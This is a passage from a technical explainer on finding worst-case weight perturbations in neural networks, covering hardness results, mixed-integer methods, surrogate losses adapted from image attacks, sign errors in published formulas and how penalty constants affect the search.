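This theorem is about maximising accuracy with unrestricted weights, whereas the weight-perturbation problem minimises accuracy inside a box. Maximising and minimising are equivalent here, since flipping every label turns one into the other. But the box changes the problem substantially, so the theorem does not cover the search for the worst classifier close to a given one. Without the box, reversing the sign of every weight and of the threshold turns a two-class linear classifier with 99% accuracy into one with 1%.

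The problem is also hard within a small box, by a short argument that is not in the paper. Suppose each example has one more input, a tiny positive number if the correct label is "yes" and a tiny negative one if it is "no". That input has weight 1, and the other weights and the threshold are 0. The classifier is then right about every example, but by such small margins that tiny changes to the other weights can determine its answers. Finding the worst change is therefore as hard as the original problem. No trained network looks much like this. Assuming P ≠ NP, the hardness result rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every network and dataset, but it doesn't establish how hard the search is for a particular digit classifier. Feldman and colleagues mention easier cases, such as examples that a halfspace can separate with a wide margin.

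*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that the strong NP-hardness results apply only to algorithms that must return a halfspace, and a learner may be free to return another kind of classifier. This exception does not help a search for weight perturbations, which must return a set of weights for the network in question. Surrogates do not avoid the problem in general either. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) notes that the approximation ratio can be arbitrarily large for halfspaces found through a convex surrogate.

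### Exact methods for whole networks

For small networks, worst-case changes to the input can be found exactly, usually with mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints on a mixture of continuous and whole-number variables. Tong and colleagues set out the standard formulation, with one variable per ReLU that equals 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Once those values are fixed, the rest of the problem is linear. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied this approach to a digit classifier, allowing each pixel of an input image to change by up to 0.1. They found a damaging change for 4.38% of the images and proved that none exists for the rest.

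The method does not transfer to weights. In a network with fixed weights, each unknown activation is multiplied by a constant. If the weights can also change, then from the second layer on, unknown weights multiply unknown activations, and the constraints are no longer linear. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that deciding whether any permitted combination of parameter errors can drive a network's output into a specified region is complete for the class ∃ℝ. This class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP and may well be larger, and the general problem has a compact mixed-integer linear formulation only if the two classes are equal.

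Wurm's result holds even for networks with no non-linear functions, for which the corresponding questions about inputs are easy. It also holds when the permitted errors shrink as the network grows, so tighter tolerances do not make the worst case easy. However, his problem is to reach an output region rather than to count errors. His construction also needs some parameters to act in two places, as they do in convolutional layers, and he leaves open the case where every parameter acts in only one place and has its own bound. A search over a dataset applies each weight to many images, which is a kind of sharing, but that does not make it an instance of his theorem.

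The last layer is an exception. If only its weights can move, its inputs are known constants for each image, and a mixed-integer program can count the errors using extra 0/1 variables for the images. A single image doesn't require a solver, because the worst case can be found by moving every weight by the full bound in favour of each rival class in turn and keeping the case with the lowest margin. With many images, the solver must also determine which ones to misclassify. He and Little tried a mixed-integer solver on the related linear classification problem and found it faster than branch and bound on small datasets, but its running times were less predictable than those of branch and bound or their own algorithm.

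### Where a direct search makes sense

Direct methods are a good choice for problems with few parameters. The optical hardware mentioned earlier has 32, so a finite-difference gradient takes 33 evaluations instead of millions. With ten parameters, an engineer can test every combination of three values per parameter in 59,049 runs, fewer than the 100,000 random draws that Yan and colleagues used. The grid covers the whole box evenly, though it may miss a worst point that lies between its values.

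Gradient-free methods may also be the only option when the model of the hardware has no gradients. A physical chip provides no derivatives, and a circuit simulator may not either. If the simulator or chip outputs logits, a finite-difference or evolutionary search can still use the margins and keep accuracy for the final measurement. In the three-image example, moving the weight by 0.005 leaves accuracy at 100% but reduces B's margin from 0.05 to 0.025.

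## Replacing accuracy with a differentiable surrogate

Margins have slopes where accuracy has none, so a gradient search can work with a function s of each example's margin. The search minimises the total

$$S(\Delta W)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\bigl(m_i(\Delta W)\bigr)$$

instead of the number of correct answers. Its gradient is

$$\nabla S=\sum_{i=1}^{n} s'(m_i)\,\nabla m_i$$

where ∇mᵢ lists how fast example i's margin changes with each weight, and s′ is the slope of s. The network and the data determine ∇mᵢ. The surrogate determines only s′(mᵢ), which is the influence of example i on the next step. Choosing a surrogate therefore means choosing which examples steer the search, and the main question is how much to count an example that the network already gets wrong.

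### Seven functions borrowed from image attacks

The candidates in the compute-in-memory papers seem to come from work on altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give an answer of the attacker's choosing, for example reading a 7 as a 1. The condition "the network answers t" jumps between true and false just as accuracy does. They replaced it with a function f that should be zero or negative exactly when the network answers t, and they tested seven versions. The most effective was

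$$f_6=\max(z_r-z_t,\ 0)$$

where z_t is the logit of the target class and z_r is the highest logit among the other classes. While another class leads, f₆ is the size of its lead, and lowering f₆ closes the gap. Once the target class leads, f₆ is zero and the attack has succeeded.

Yan and colleagues apply the same idea to weights. They ask for a function p that is zero or positive exactly when the network classifies an example correctly, and they minimise the sum of p over the dataset. Their seven candidates follow Carlini and Wagner's in order and form, including an odd constant in the fifth. However, t is the attacker's chosen wrong answer in the image attack and the correct label in the weight search, so a formula that pulls the network towards t causes errors in the image attack but corrects them in the weight search.

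The table uses one notation for all the lists, with z for logits and q for softmax probabilities. In it, r is always the strongest class other than t, and softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of max(u, 0). The words in brackets show how minimising each entry affects accuracy.

| | Carlini and Wagner, t = target class | Yan and colleagues, 2022, t = correct label | Yan and colleagues, 2023, t = correct label |
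|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − cross-entropy | 1 − cross-entropy (lowers) | cross-entropy − 1 (raises) |
| 2 | max(q_r − q_t, 0) | max(z_r − z_t, 0) (raises) | max(z_t − z_r, 0) (lowers) |
| 3 | softplus(q_r − q_t) − log 2 | softplus(z_r − z_t) − log 2 (raises) | softplus(z_t − z_r) − log 2 (lowers) |
| 4 | max(0.5 − q_t, 0) | max(0.5 − z_t, 0) (raises) | max(z_t − 0.5, 0) (lowers) |
| 5 | −log(2q_t − 2) | −log(2z_t − 2) (raises) | log(2z_t − 2) (lowers) |
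| 6 | max(z_r − z_t, 0) | max(q_r − q_t, 0) (raises) | max(q_t − q_r, 0) (lowers) |
| 7 | softplus(z_r − z_t) − log 2 | softplus(q_r − q_t) − log 2 (raises) | softplus(q_t − q_r) − log 2 (lowers) |
| Chosen | entry 6 | max(z_r − z_t, 0) (raises) | max(z_r − z_t, 0) (raises) |

### Correcting the signs

In the 2022 list, only the first entry, cross-entropy, has the right sign. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. The 2023 version reverses the signs of all seven entries, which corrects the other six but makes the cross-entropy entry wrong, since minimising cross-entropy is ordinary training.

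Neither version reverses the function given in the papers as the chosen one. With t as the correct label, max(z_r − z_t, 0) is zero for every correct answer and positive for every wrong one. A search that minimised it on LeNet would get no gradient from the 99% of images that the network classifies correctly, and the other 1% would push the weights towards fixing the errors. Such a search could hardly have reduced LeNet's accuracy to 7.35%. The experiments presumably used the opposite sign, max(z_t − z_r, 0), which is the margin m with its negative values replaced by zero. If so, the printed formula is wrong but the results are unaffected. Anyone who implements the formula as printed will get a search that improves the network.

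The stated test, p ≥ 0, also fails because a function clipped at zero is never negative, so every example passes, even if it is misclassified. For the corrected function the test should be p > 0, because max(m, 0) is positive exactly when m is. Entries 4 and 5 fail with either sign. A threshold of 0.5 makes some sense for probabilities, since a class with more than half of the total must have the highest probability, but logits have no fixed scale. A network can classify one example correctly when the true class has a logit of 0.3 and misclassify another when it has a logit of 12. The fifth entry is also undefined for any logit of 1 or less.

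Some of the confusion predates Yan and colleagues' list. Carlini and Wagner's own fifth function takes the logarithm of 2q_t − 2, which is never positive when q_t is a probability. They may have meant −log(2q_t). Their first function, as printed, pushes the image away from the target class. A survey of image attacks, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), then restates their test with "≥ 0" in place of "≤ 0" and describes the logits as softmax outputs. Yan and colleagues' list has the same two changes, so they may have worked from this survey or a similar summary.

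In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by maximising a margin loss, defined as the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the true class. A positive value means the attack has succeeded. This loss equals −m, so maximising it is the same as minimising m.

### What each function does to the search

From here on, t is the correct label, m is z_t − z_r, and a lower value of each function should mean more damage. Several slopes involve the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

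$$\sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The table gives each surrogate and its slope for a two-class classifier, where both depend only on the margin m. In the fourth and fifth rows, g is the difference between the two probabilities, q_t − q_r, which equals 2σ(m) − 1. The table omits additive constants of log 2 because they do not affect the slope.

| Surrogate | Formula | Slope s′(m) | m = 5 | m = 0.1 | m = −5 |
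|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | −log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | σ(−m) | 0.007 | 0.475 | 0.993 |
| Clipped margin | max(m, 0) | 1 if m > 0, 0 if m < 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus of the margin | log(1 + eᵐ) | σ(m) | 0.993 | 0.525 | 0.007 |
| Clipped probability gap | max(g, 0) | 2σ(m)σ(−m) if m > 0, 0 if m < 0 | 0.013 | 0.499 | 0 |
| Softplus of the probability gap | log(1 + eᵍ) | 2σ(m)σ(−m)σ(g) | 0.010 | 0.256 | 0.004 |
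| Steep sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | σ(m/τ) | σ(m/τ)σ(−m/τ)/τ | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.97 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

With negative cross-entropy, an image that is wrong by 5 has almost 150 times the influence of one that is right by 5. The function has no lower limit, so the search can always gain by making a lost image worse, and it may spend much of its permitted movement that way. With more than two classes, the gradient of log q_t mixes all the rivals in proportion to their probabilities:

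$$\nabla \log q_t=\sum_{j\ne t} q_j\,(\nabla z_t-\nabla z_j)$$

The clipped margin gives every correctly classified image the same influence and drops an image as soon as it is misclassified. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the gradient ten times longer without changing its direction, which is convenient because the scale of the logits has no effect on accuracy. However, because images drop out right at the decision boundary, later steps that follow the remaining images can easily make a dropped image correct again. For image attacks, Carlini and Wagner offer a variant that stays active until the target class leads by κ. For the weight search, it becomes max(m, −κ). They set κ to 0 in their attacks, where each image has its own perturbation. When thousands of images share one perturbation, a small positive κ is probably more useful, but with a large κ the search again spends steps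 on images that are already wrong.

The softplus of the margin is a smooth version of the clipped margin. For two classes, its slope is one minus the slope of negative cross-entropy, so images classified correctly by a wide margin have the most influence on the gradient, and clearly misclassified images have little.

The slopes of the two functions of the probability gap shrink towards zero for images that the network gets wrong, but also for those it gets right with confidence. At a margin of 20, the slope of the clipped version is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Yan and colleagues note that an unperturbed LeNet always has a confidence close to 1, so a search would start where the function is nearly flat. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on digits, the clipped probability gap found an altered image in only 44% to 74% of average cases, depending on how they kept the pixels in range, while the logit version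 never failed.

Their explanation is that the logit of the target class changes almost linearly between the original image and the altered one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. The gradient of one softmax-based function averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the nearest successful one. Their attack adds the surrogate, multiplied by a constant c, to the size of the change. A constant large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, when the search should keep the change small. The weight search of Yan and colleagues also has such a constant, so it would be vulnerable to the same problem.

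Scaling up the logits can make this worse without changing any prediction. Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a training method that divides the logits by a constant T during training but not afterwards. The finished network's logits are therefore about T times larger than usual, so the softmax saturates and its gradient is almost always zero. Older attacks that relied on the softmax failed on these networks, even though there were altered images that the networks would misclassify.

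The steep sigmoid, which is in neither list of seven, is close to 1 when the margin is well above τ and close to 0 when the margin is well below −τ, so its sum over the dataset is close to the number of correct answers. Only images within a few τ of the boundary have much influence on the gradient. As τ shrinks, the sum approaches the exact count (with ties counting as half), but the slopes vanish away from the boundary and the sum becomes a step function again. In 32-bit arithmetic, if the software computes the slope from σ and 1 − σ, a correct image with a margin above about 17τ contributes exactly zero to the gradient. The right τ therefore depends on the typical size of the margins, and multiplying the logits by 10 has the same effect as dividing τ by 10.

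With two classes, the softmax probability gap is 2σ(m) − 1, so without clipping it has the same minimiser as a sigmoid with τ = 1. Dividing the logits by 0.1 before the softmax would give the steep version of the sigmoid instead.

### Testing the claim of equivalence

Yan and colleagues write that minimising the surrogate and minimising accuracy become "strictly equivalent" if the perturbation makes the network misclassify all the data. This is true for the corrected clipped margin. Its terms are never negative, so their sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means that no margin is positive. Every example is then misclassified or tied, and the accuracy formula counts a tie as an error. So if the box contains a perturbation that makes the network misclassify every example, the surrogate's minimum is zero, and every perturbation that reaches it gives an accuracy of zero. When a search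 reaches 0% accuracy, as theirs did on ResNet-18, no other surrogate could have found a lower accuracy.

The claim is false for softplus. Suppose one permitted perturbation gives three examples margins of −0.1 each, so all three are wrong, and another gives them margins of 0.5, −5 and −5, so two are wrong. The softplus sums are 1.93 and 0.99, so a perfect minimiser would select the second perturbation, although the first causes more errors.

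The clipped margin can also be misleading when no permitted perturbation breaks every example. Suppose a search could give four examples any of the following sets of margins.

| Margins | Accuracy | Sum of clipped margins | Total cross-entropy | Sum of σ(m/0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 100% | 0.4 | 2.58 | 2.92 |
| −9, 1, 1, 1 | 75% | 3 | 9.94 | 3.00 |
| 2, −1, −1, −1 | 25% | 2 | 4.07 | 1.00 |
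| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0% | 0 | 3.90 | 0.03 |

The clipped sum measures how far the correct examples are from failing. A search that minimises it would rank the first row as more damaging than the third, because four barely correct examples sum to 0.4, while three failures and one comfortable success sum to 2. Yet the network gets all four examples right in the first row and three of the four wrong in the third.

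Cross-entropy fails in another way, because one very bad error can outweigh many small ones. A search that maximises it would choose the second of the four rows, where one example that is wrong by 9 contributes 9.00 to the total of 9.94, over the last row, where every answer is narrowly wrong. The clipped margin does not depend on how wrong an incorrect answer is, but it does depend on how far the remaining correct answers are from the boundary.

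The sigmoid selects the right row and correctly ranks the third row second. But it gives the first row a slightly lower value than the second, because a margin of 0.1 is no larger than τ and counts as only 0.73 of a correct answer. With τ = 0.01, the first row would have a value of almost exactly 4, and all the rows would be in the right order.

### Maximising an upper bound

The trouble with cross-entropy has a general cause, which Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) describe for attacks on inputs in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. If each example scores 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, suitably scaled cross-entropy is never below this score, so it is an upper bound on the error. This makes it a good function to minimise in training, because pushing the bound down forces the error down too. An attacker wants to raise the error, but raising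 the bound does not guarantee this, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

They illustrate this with two outcomes for one image and K classes. In outcome A, the true class has a probability just above 1/K and the other classes have 1/K or slightly less. In outcome B, the true class has just under 0.5 and one rival has just over 0.5. With K = 1,000, the cross-entropy is about 6.9 for A and 0.69 for B. A search that maximises it will choose A, where the network is still right, over B, where it is wrong. Cross-entropy can be written as

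$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne t}e^{\,z_j-z_t}\Bigr)$$

and so it adds up the strength of all the rivals, whereas a misclassification takes only one.

Robey and colleagues also give an example that can be checked by hand. A linear classifier has three classes with logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), which gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Maximising the cross-entropy moves it by (0, 0.8) and gives logits of 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still picks the correct class. Minimising the margin moves it by about (0.57, 0.57) and gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier picks the third class. The cross-entropy is lower in the second case, 0.92 against 0.97, because raising the third class's logit lowers the second's by the same amount.

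For a single example with its own perturbation, the margin can replace the error exactly. Robey and colleagues prove that if the lowest reachable margin is negative, the perturbation that attains it causes a misclassification, and if it is positive, no permitted perturbation does. This holds for any network, although a gradient method may fail to find the lowest margin. Their attack runs a separate search against each rival class and keeps the best result. On nine robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, it came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and took about a fifth of the time on average. An existing attack that also targets one class at a time did as well or very slightly better in the same number of steps, so the strong results are probably due more to the objective than to the particular algorithm.

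The proof does not carry over to a perturbation that all the images share. It establishes exactness for each example's own problem, which is the right side of the earlier inequality between individual and shared worst cases. Over a dataset, the sum of margins differs from the count of errors, as the four sets of margins showed. Searching separately for each rival class doesn't scale either, because each of n images may have a different rival, which gives (K − 1)ⁿ possible assignments. A weight search usually uses whichever rival is strongest at the current step instead.

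One can also smooth the choice of rival. In an appendix, Robey and colleagues replace the strongest rival's lead with

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\log\sum_{j\ne t}e^{\,\mu(z_j-z_t)}$$

and describe the result as a lower bound on the original. In fact it is never smaller than the largest lead, and it can exceed it by up to log(K − 1)/μ. With ten classes that is 2.2 for μ = 1 and 0.22 for μ = 10. Subtracting this constant gives a true lower bound and leaves the maximum in the same place.

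*Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024) extends the argument to weights. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) trains a network by repeatedly searching for nearby weights with a high loss, then adjusting the network to do well there. The paper keeps cross-entropy for the adjustment, but its search maximises a lower bound on the error, such as tanh(−m). If tanh(−m) averages 0.6 over a dataset, at least 60% of the answers must be wrong. For a large dataset, no finite average cross-entropy gives this kind of guarantee. Since tanh(−m) = 1 − 2σ(2m), maximising it is the same as minimising a sigmoid with τ = 0.5.

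A surrogate that bounds the accuracy in the right direction can still favour the wrong perturbation if it follows the step from right to wrong too loosely. In the earlier softplus example, the sum of tanh(−m) is 0.30 for the perturbation that breaks all three examples and 1.54 for the one that breaks two, so maximising it favours the weaker perturbation. Softplus divided by log 2 is also a valid bound, from above, on the number of correct answers. A sigmoid with τ = 0.1 gives 0.81 and 0.99, so minimising it favours the perturbation that breaks all three.

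### Three examples that share two weights

We can illustrate all of this with a weight search on a small linear classifier. It has two classes, no threshold and weights of (1, 1), and each weight can change by up to 0.5. To simplify the arithmetic, we multiply each input by 1 or −1 according to its label, so that the weighted sum is the margin and a positive sum means a correct answer.

| Example | Input | Margin at (1, 1) | Margin at (1.5, 0.5) | Margin at (0.5, 1.5) |
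|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−10, 11) | 1 | −9.5 | 11.5 |
| B | (1.2, −0.8) | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| C | (1.0, −0.7) | 0.3 | 1.15 | −0.55 |

At the start, all three answers are correct. A fails only if the second weight is less than 10/11 of the first. B fails only if the second weight is more than 1.5 times the first, and C only if it is more than about 1.43 times. No perturbation can therefore make A fail along with B or C, so the true minimum is one correct answer out of three. The point (0.5, 1.5), where B and C both fail, reaches this minimum.

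Now take one full step, in which each weight moves by 0.5 against the sign of its gradient.

| Surrogate to minimise | Influence of A, B and C | Gradient | Step leads to | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | 0.27, 0.40, 0.43 | (−1.78, 2.34) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 of 3 |
| Clipped margin | 1, 1, 1 | (−7.8, 9.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 of 3 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | 0.0005, 0.18, 0.45 | (0.66, −0.45) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 of 3 |

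Each gradient is the sum of the three examples' inputs, each multiplied by that example's influence. The clipped margin gives the examples equal influence, but A's inputs are about ten times larger than the others', so A alone determines the direction. Cross-entropy gives A somewhat less influence, but the reduction is far too small to offset the factor of ten. The sigmoid gives A almost no influence, because a margin of 1 is ten times τ, so B and C determine the direction. The first two surrogates in effect count A by the size of its inputs, whereas accuracy counts every example equally.

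Even an exact optimiser would miss the true worst case with either surrogate, because each has its optimum at a point where two of the three answers are still correct. Total cross-entropy is highest in the box at (1.5, 0.5), where it is 10.0, compared with 2.0 at the true worst case. The sum of clipped margins is lowest at (0.55, 0.5), where A is exactly tied and B and C are correct. It is 0.46 there and 11.5 at the true worst case.

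The sigmoid's success is partly lucky. A is the easiest of the three to break, because its inputs are large enough that moving each weight by 0.05 will do it. The sigmoid doesn't account for this because it measures closeness by the margin, not by how far the weights must move. That helps here because breaking A rules out breaking B and C.

If A's second input is 10.1 instead of 11, A's margin is 0.1 and its influence rises to 1.97. The gradient becomes (−19.0, 19.4), and the full step leads to (1.5, 0.5) with two correct answers, as with the other surrogates. Changing τ does not help, because A now has both the smallest margin and the largest inputs. But the sigmoid sum is still lowest in the box at the true worst case, where it is 1.01, compared with 2.00 at the point the step reaches. The gradient at the starting point leads the search the wrong way, and a different starting point can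 fix that. From (0.7, 1.2), for instance, B and C dominate, and a full step ends at (0.5, 1.5) after clipping to the box. Carlini and Wagner start their attack from several random points for much the same reason.

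## Keeping the perturbation within its bound

The surrogate gives a gradient method a direction to follow but does not keep the perturbation within its bound. One way to do that is to add a penalty on the perturbation's size to the objective, as Yan and colleagues do in their main method. Another is to take each step without constraint and then move any weight that has passed its limit back to that limit. The second approach is easier to get right when the bound is a simple limit on each weight.

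### Charging for size

In the 2022 paper, Yan and colleagues fold the constraint into the objective and minimise

$$c\,S(\Delta W)+\Bigl(\max_i|\Delta W_i|-th_g\Bigr)$$

where S is the surrogate summed over the dataset, with its sign corrected, and c is a positive constant. A larger c puts more emphasis on damage and less on size. In 2023, Yan and colleagues named the method LWC, for Lagrange-based Worst-Case analysis. In outline it works as follows.

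1. Choose a value of c and start from ΔW = 0.
2. Compute the expression on the images, and its gradient with respect to ΔW.
3. Update ΔW with Adam, a form of gradient descent that averages each weight's recent gradients and divides by their typical size. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations.
4. Measure max|ΔW|. If it is within th_g, try a larger c. If not, try a smaller one.
5. Continue by binary search, halving the range of possible values each time. Keep the perturbation from the largest c that respects the bound, and count the correct answers under it.

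The table below lists the published settings, plus a last column that is not in the paper. ConvNet is a small image classifier, VGG-16 is a larger one with 16 layers, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | c | Learning rate | Iterations | Learning rate × iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 0.005 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.001 |
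| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 20 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 20 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.01 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.01 |

The values of c span seven powers of ten, even for ResNet-18 alone. A value that works in one experiment therefore doesn't indicate what will work in the next, and the binary search should search over the exponent of c rather than c itself.

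Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. If each of the 500 iterations were a single step, LeNet's weights could have moved only about 0.005, yet many of them ended at 0.03. An "iteration" was presumably a full pass through the data, with one step for each mini-batch (a small group of images). Taking only 500 steps with these settings would make the search much weaker.

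The value of c for LeNet is also puzzling. The paper plots error rate and perturbation size for c between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁷, but lists 10⁻³ as the value the binary search found, which is 10,000 times the top of the plotted range. The digit test set has 10,000 images, so the plot and the listed value could agree if the plot used the sum of the surrogate over that set and the final run used the average. The paper does not explain the difference. It is safer to search for c from scratch in a new implementation.

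### What the size term does to each weight

The bound th_g appears in the expression, but it is a constant, so its gradient is zero. The search therefore takes the same steps for a bound of 0.03 as for a bound of 0.3, and only step 4 enforces the limit. The size term also pushes the perturbation towards zero even when every weight is well within the bound, although the original problem allows a perturbation of any size up to the bound.

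The maximum causes a second difficulty, because its gradient is 1 or −1 for the weight that has moved furthest and zero for all the others. If several weights tie, the software either picks one or shares the gradient among them. Suppose three weights have moved by 0.0310, 0.0309 and 0.0308. The next step pulls the first one back while the other two keep moving outwards, and the step after that pulls back the second. When 60,000 weights move outwards together, the penalty pulls back only one of them per step.

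For every weight except the largest, the whole gradient is c times the slope of the surrogate. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so c mostly cancels and barely affects how fast these weights move. It has more effect when the gradient is so small that it is comparable to the constant Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. This constant defaults to 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch, the software used in these experiments. Values of c between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁷ could easily produce gradients of that order, so some of the plotted growth in size with c may come from this constant rather than from a balance between damage and size.

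Carlini and Wagner met the problem with the maximum in their attack on images and replaced it with a penalty on every entry above a threshold. They lower the threshold in stages because they want the smallest change that works. A weight search already knows its limit and can fix the threshold at th_g:

$$c\,S(\Delta W)+\sum_i\max\bigl(|\Delta W_i|-th_g,\ 0\bigr)$$

Now every weight outside the box feels a pull, and weights inside it feel none.

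### Whether some c gives the constrained answer

Yan and colleagues state that, for some c > 0, the optimum of the penalised problem matches that of the constrained problem. Their wording closely follows a sentence in Carlini and Wagner's paper, and neither paper proves the claim.

A linear example shows that the claim may be of little use. Suppose the earlier logit has 10,000 weights and a margin of 20, and the bound is 0.001. Moving every weight by a in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 10,000a. With the clipped margin as surrogate, and leaving out the constant, the expression is therefore c(20 − 10,000a) + a until the margin reaches zero at a = 0.002. If c is below 10⁻⁴, the best choice is a = 0. If c is above 10⁻⁴, it is a = 0.002, twice the bound. If c is exactly 10⁻⁴, every value from 0 to 0.002 gives the same total, so the constrained answer, 0.001, is only one of infinitely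 many optima.

Without convexity, the claim can be false outright. Suppose an input of 400 passes through a weight u, a ReLU and a weight v to form the rival's logit, while the true class's logit stays at 1. With u = v = 0.01, the rival's logit is 0.04 and the margin is 0.96. The bound is 0.03. The most harmful permitted change raises both weights by 0.03 and cuts the margin to 0.36. A change of 0.04 to each would bring it to zero. Here is the penalised expression for two values of c, again without the constant:

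| Increase in each weight | Margin | c = 0.040 | c = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.0384 | 0.0432 |
| 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.0444 | 0.0462 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |

As c increases, the optimum jumps from no change to 0.04 at a c of about 0.042, so no value of c makes 0.03 the best choice. A binary search for the largest c that respects the bound would stop just below the jump and return the unperturbed network as the worst case. The jump occurs because the damage accelerates as the two weights grow together, which can easily happen when layers multiply each other's errors.

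A real search stops after a fixed number of steps, so it may well end near 0.03 while the perturbation is still changing. The perturbation's size then depends on the learning rate and the number of iterations as much as on c.

The claim was better supported in its original setting. Carlini and Wagner penalise a function that is zero once the attack succeeds, so pushing the attack further doesn't lower the penalty. Their tests still show that the choice of c matters. With the smallest c that produced a successful attack, the change was within 5% of the best they found in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

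The same idea fixes the weight search. With the threshold penalty above, suppose that c times the slope of S for any single weight is always less than 1 in the region the search can reach. Moving a weight from outside the box back to the edge then lowers the penalty by more than it raises c times S. Every optimum therefore lies inside the box, where the penalty is zero and the expression equals c times S. Any sufficiently small c works, so the binary search is unnecessary. In the example with u and v, c = 0.02 gives 0.0192 for no change, 0.0072 for 0.03 and 0.02 for 0.04, so the optimum is correctly at 0.03. A c that is far too small slows some optimisers down, and a gradient method may still stop at a local optimum.

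### Whether size always grows with c

The binary search in LWC relies on a larger c giving a larger perturbation. Yan and colleagues support this with their LeNet plot. For exact optima it is also a theorem. Let S₁ and L₁ be the surrogate and the size at the optimum for c₁, and S₂ and L₂ those for a larger c₂. Each optimum is at least as good as the other for its own constant:

$$c_1S_1+L_1\le c_1S_2+L_2,\qquad c_2S_2+L_2\le c_2S_1+L_1$$

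Adding the two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≤ 0, so S₂ is no larger than S₁, and the first inequality then implies that L₂ is at least as large as L₁. The argument doesn't assume convexity. The theorem allows jumps, as in the example, and applies only to exact optima. Adam may stop at a poor local optimum for one c and a better one for the next, which can reverse the order.

It helps to record max|ΔW| and accuracy for every c tried, and to keep the most harmful perturbation that obeys the bound. If a run ends slightly outside the bound, its perturbation can be clipped to make it permissible, and its accuracy measured again. If max|ΔW| jumps as c changes, or ends far below th_g, the method has probably missed the constrained optimum.

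In the worst-case LeNet of the 2023 paper, 65% of the weights had either not moved or moved by the full 0.03. The other 35% had moved only part of the way, which is a good reason to continue the search from there with the clipped steps described below. It does not prove that the search fell short, because the worst perturbation of a multilayer network need not move every weight by the full amount.

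### The best single step

Near the trained weights, a smooth loss ℓ is roughly linear:

$$\ell(W+\Delta W)\approx \ell(W)+\sum_i g_i\,\Delta W_i$$

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i. For a surrogate that the search minimises, replace g with −g. The most harmful step under this approximation has an exact formula.

In a box, each weight can contribute at most ε|gᵢ|, and it does so when it moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. Hence

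$$\Delta W_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i),\qquad \text{gain}=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

In a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to the length of g times the length of ΔW. The two are equal when ΔW points along g, so

$$\Delta W=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \text{gain}=\varepsilon\|g\|_2$$

With two weights, g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.03, the solution for the box is (0.03, 0.03), with a gain of 0.21, and the solution for the ball is (0.018, 0.024), with a gain of 0.15. For the logit with 10,000 inputs of size 1, the box formula gives a drop of 300 and the ball formula gives a drop of 3, as in the earlier comparison of feasible sets.

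Both are cases of one rule. If the constraint limits the p-norm, the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the changes, then

$$\Delta W_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The ball corresponds to p = q = 2, and the box to the limit of infinite p, with q = 1. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced SAM, uses this rule. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) derives the rule from the linear approximation.

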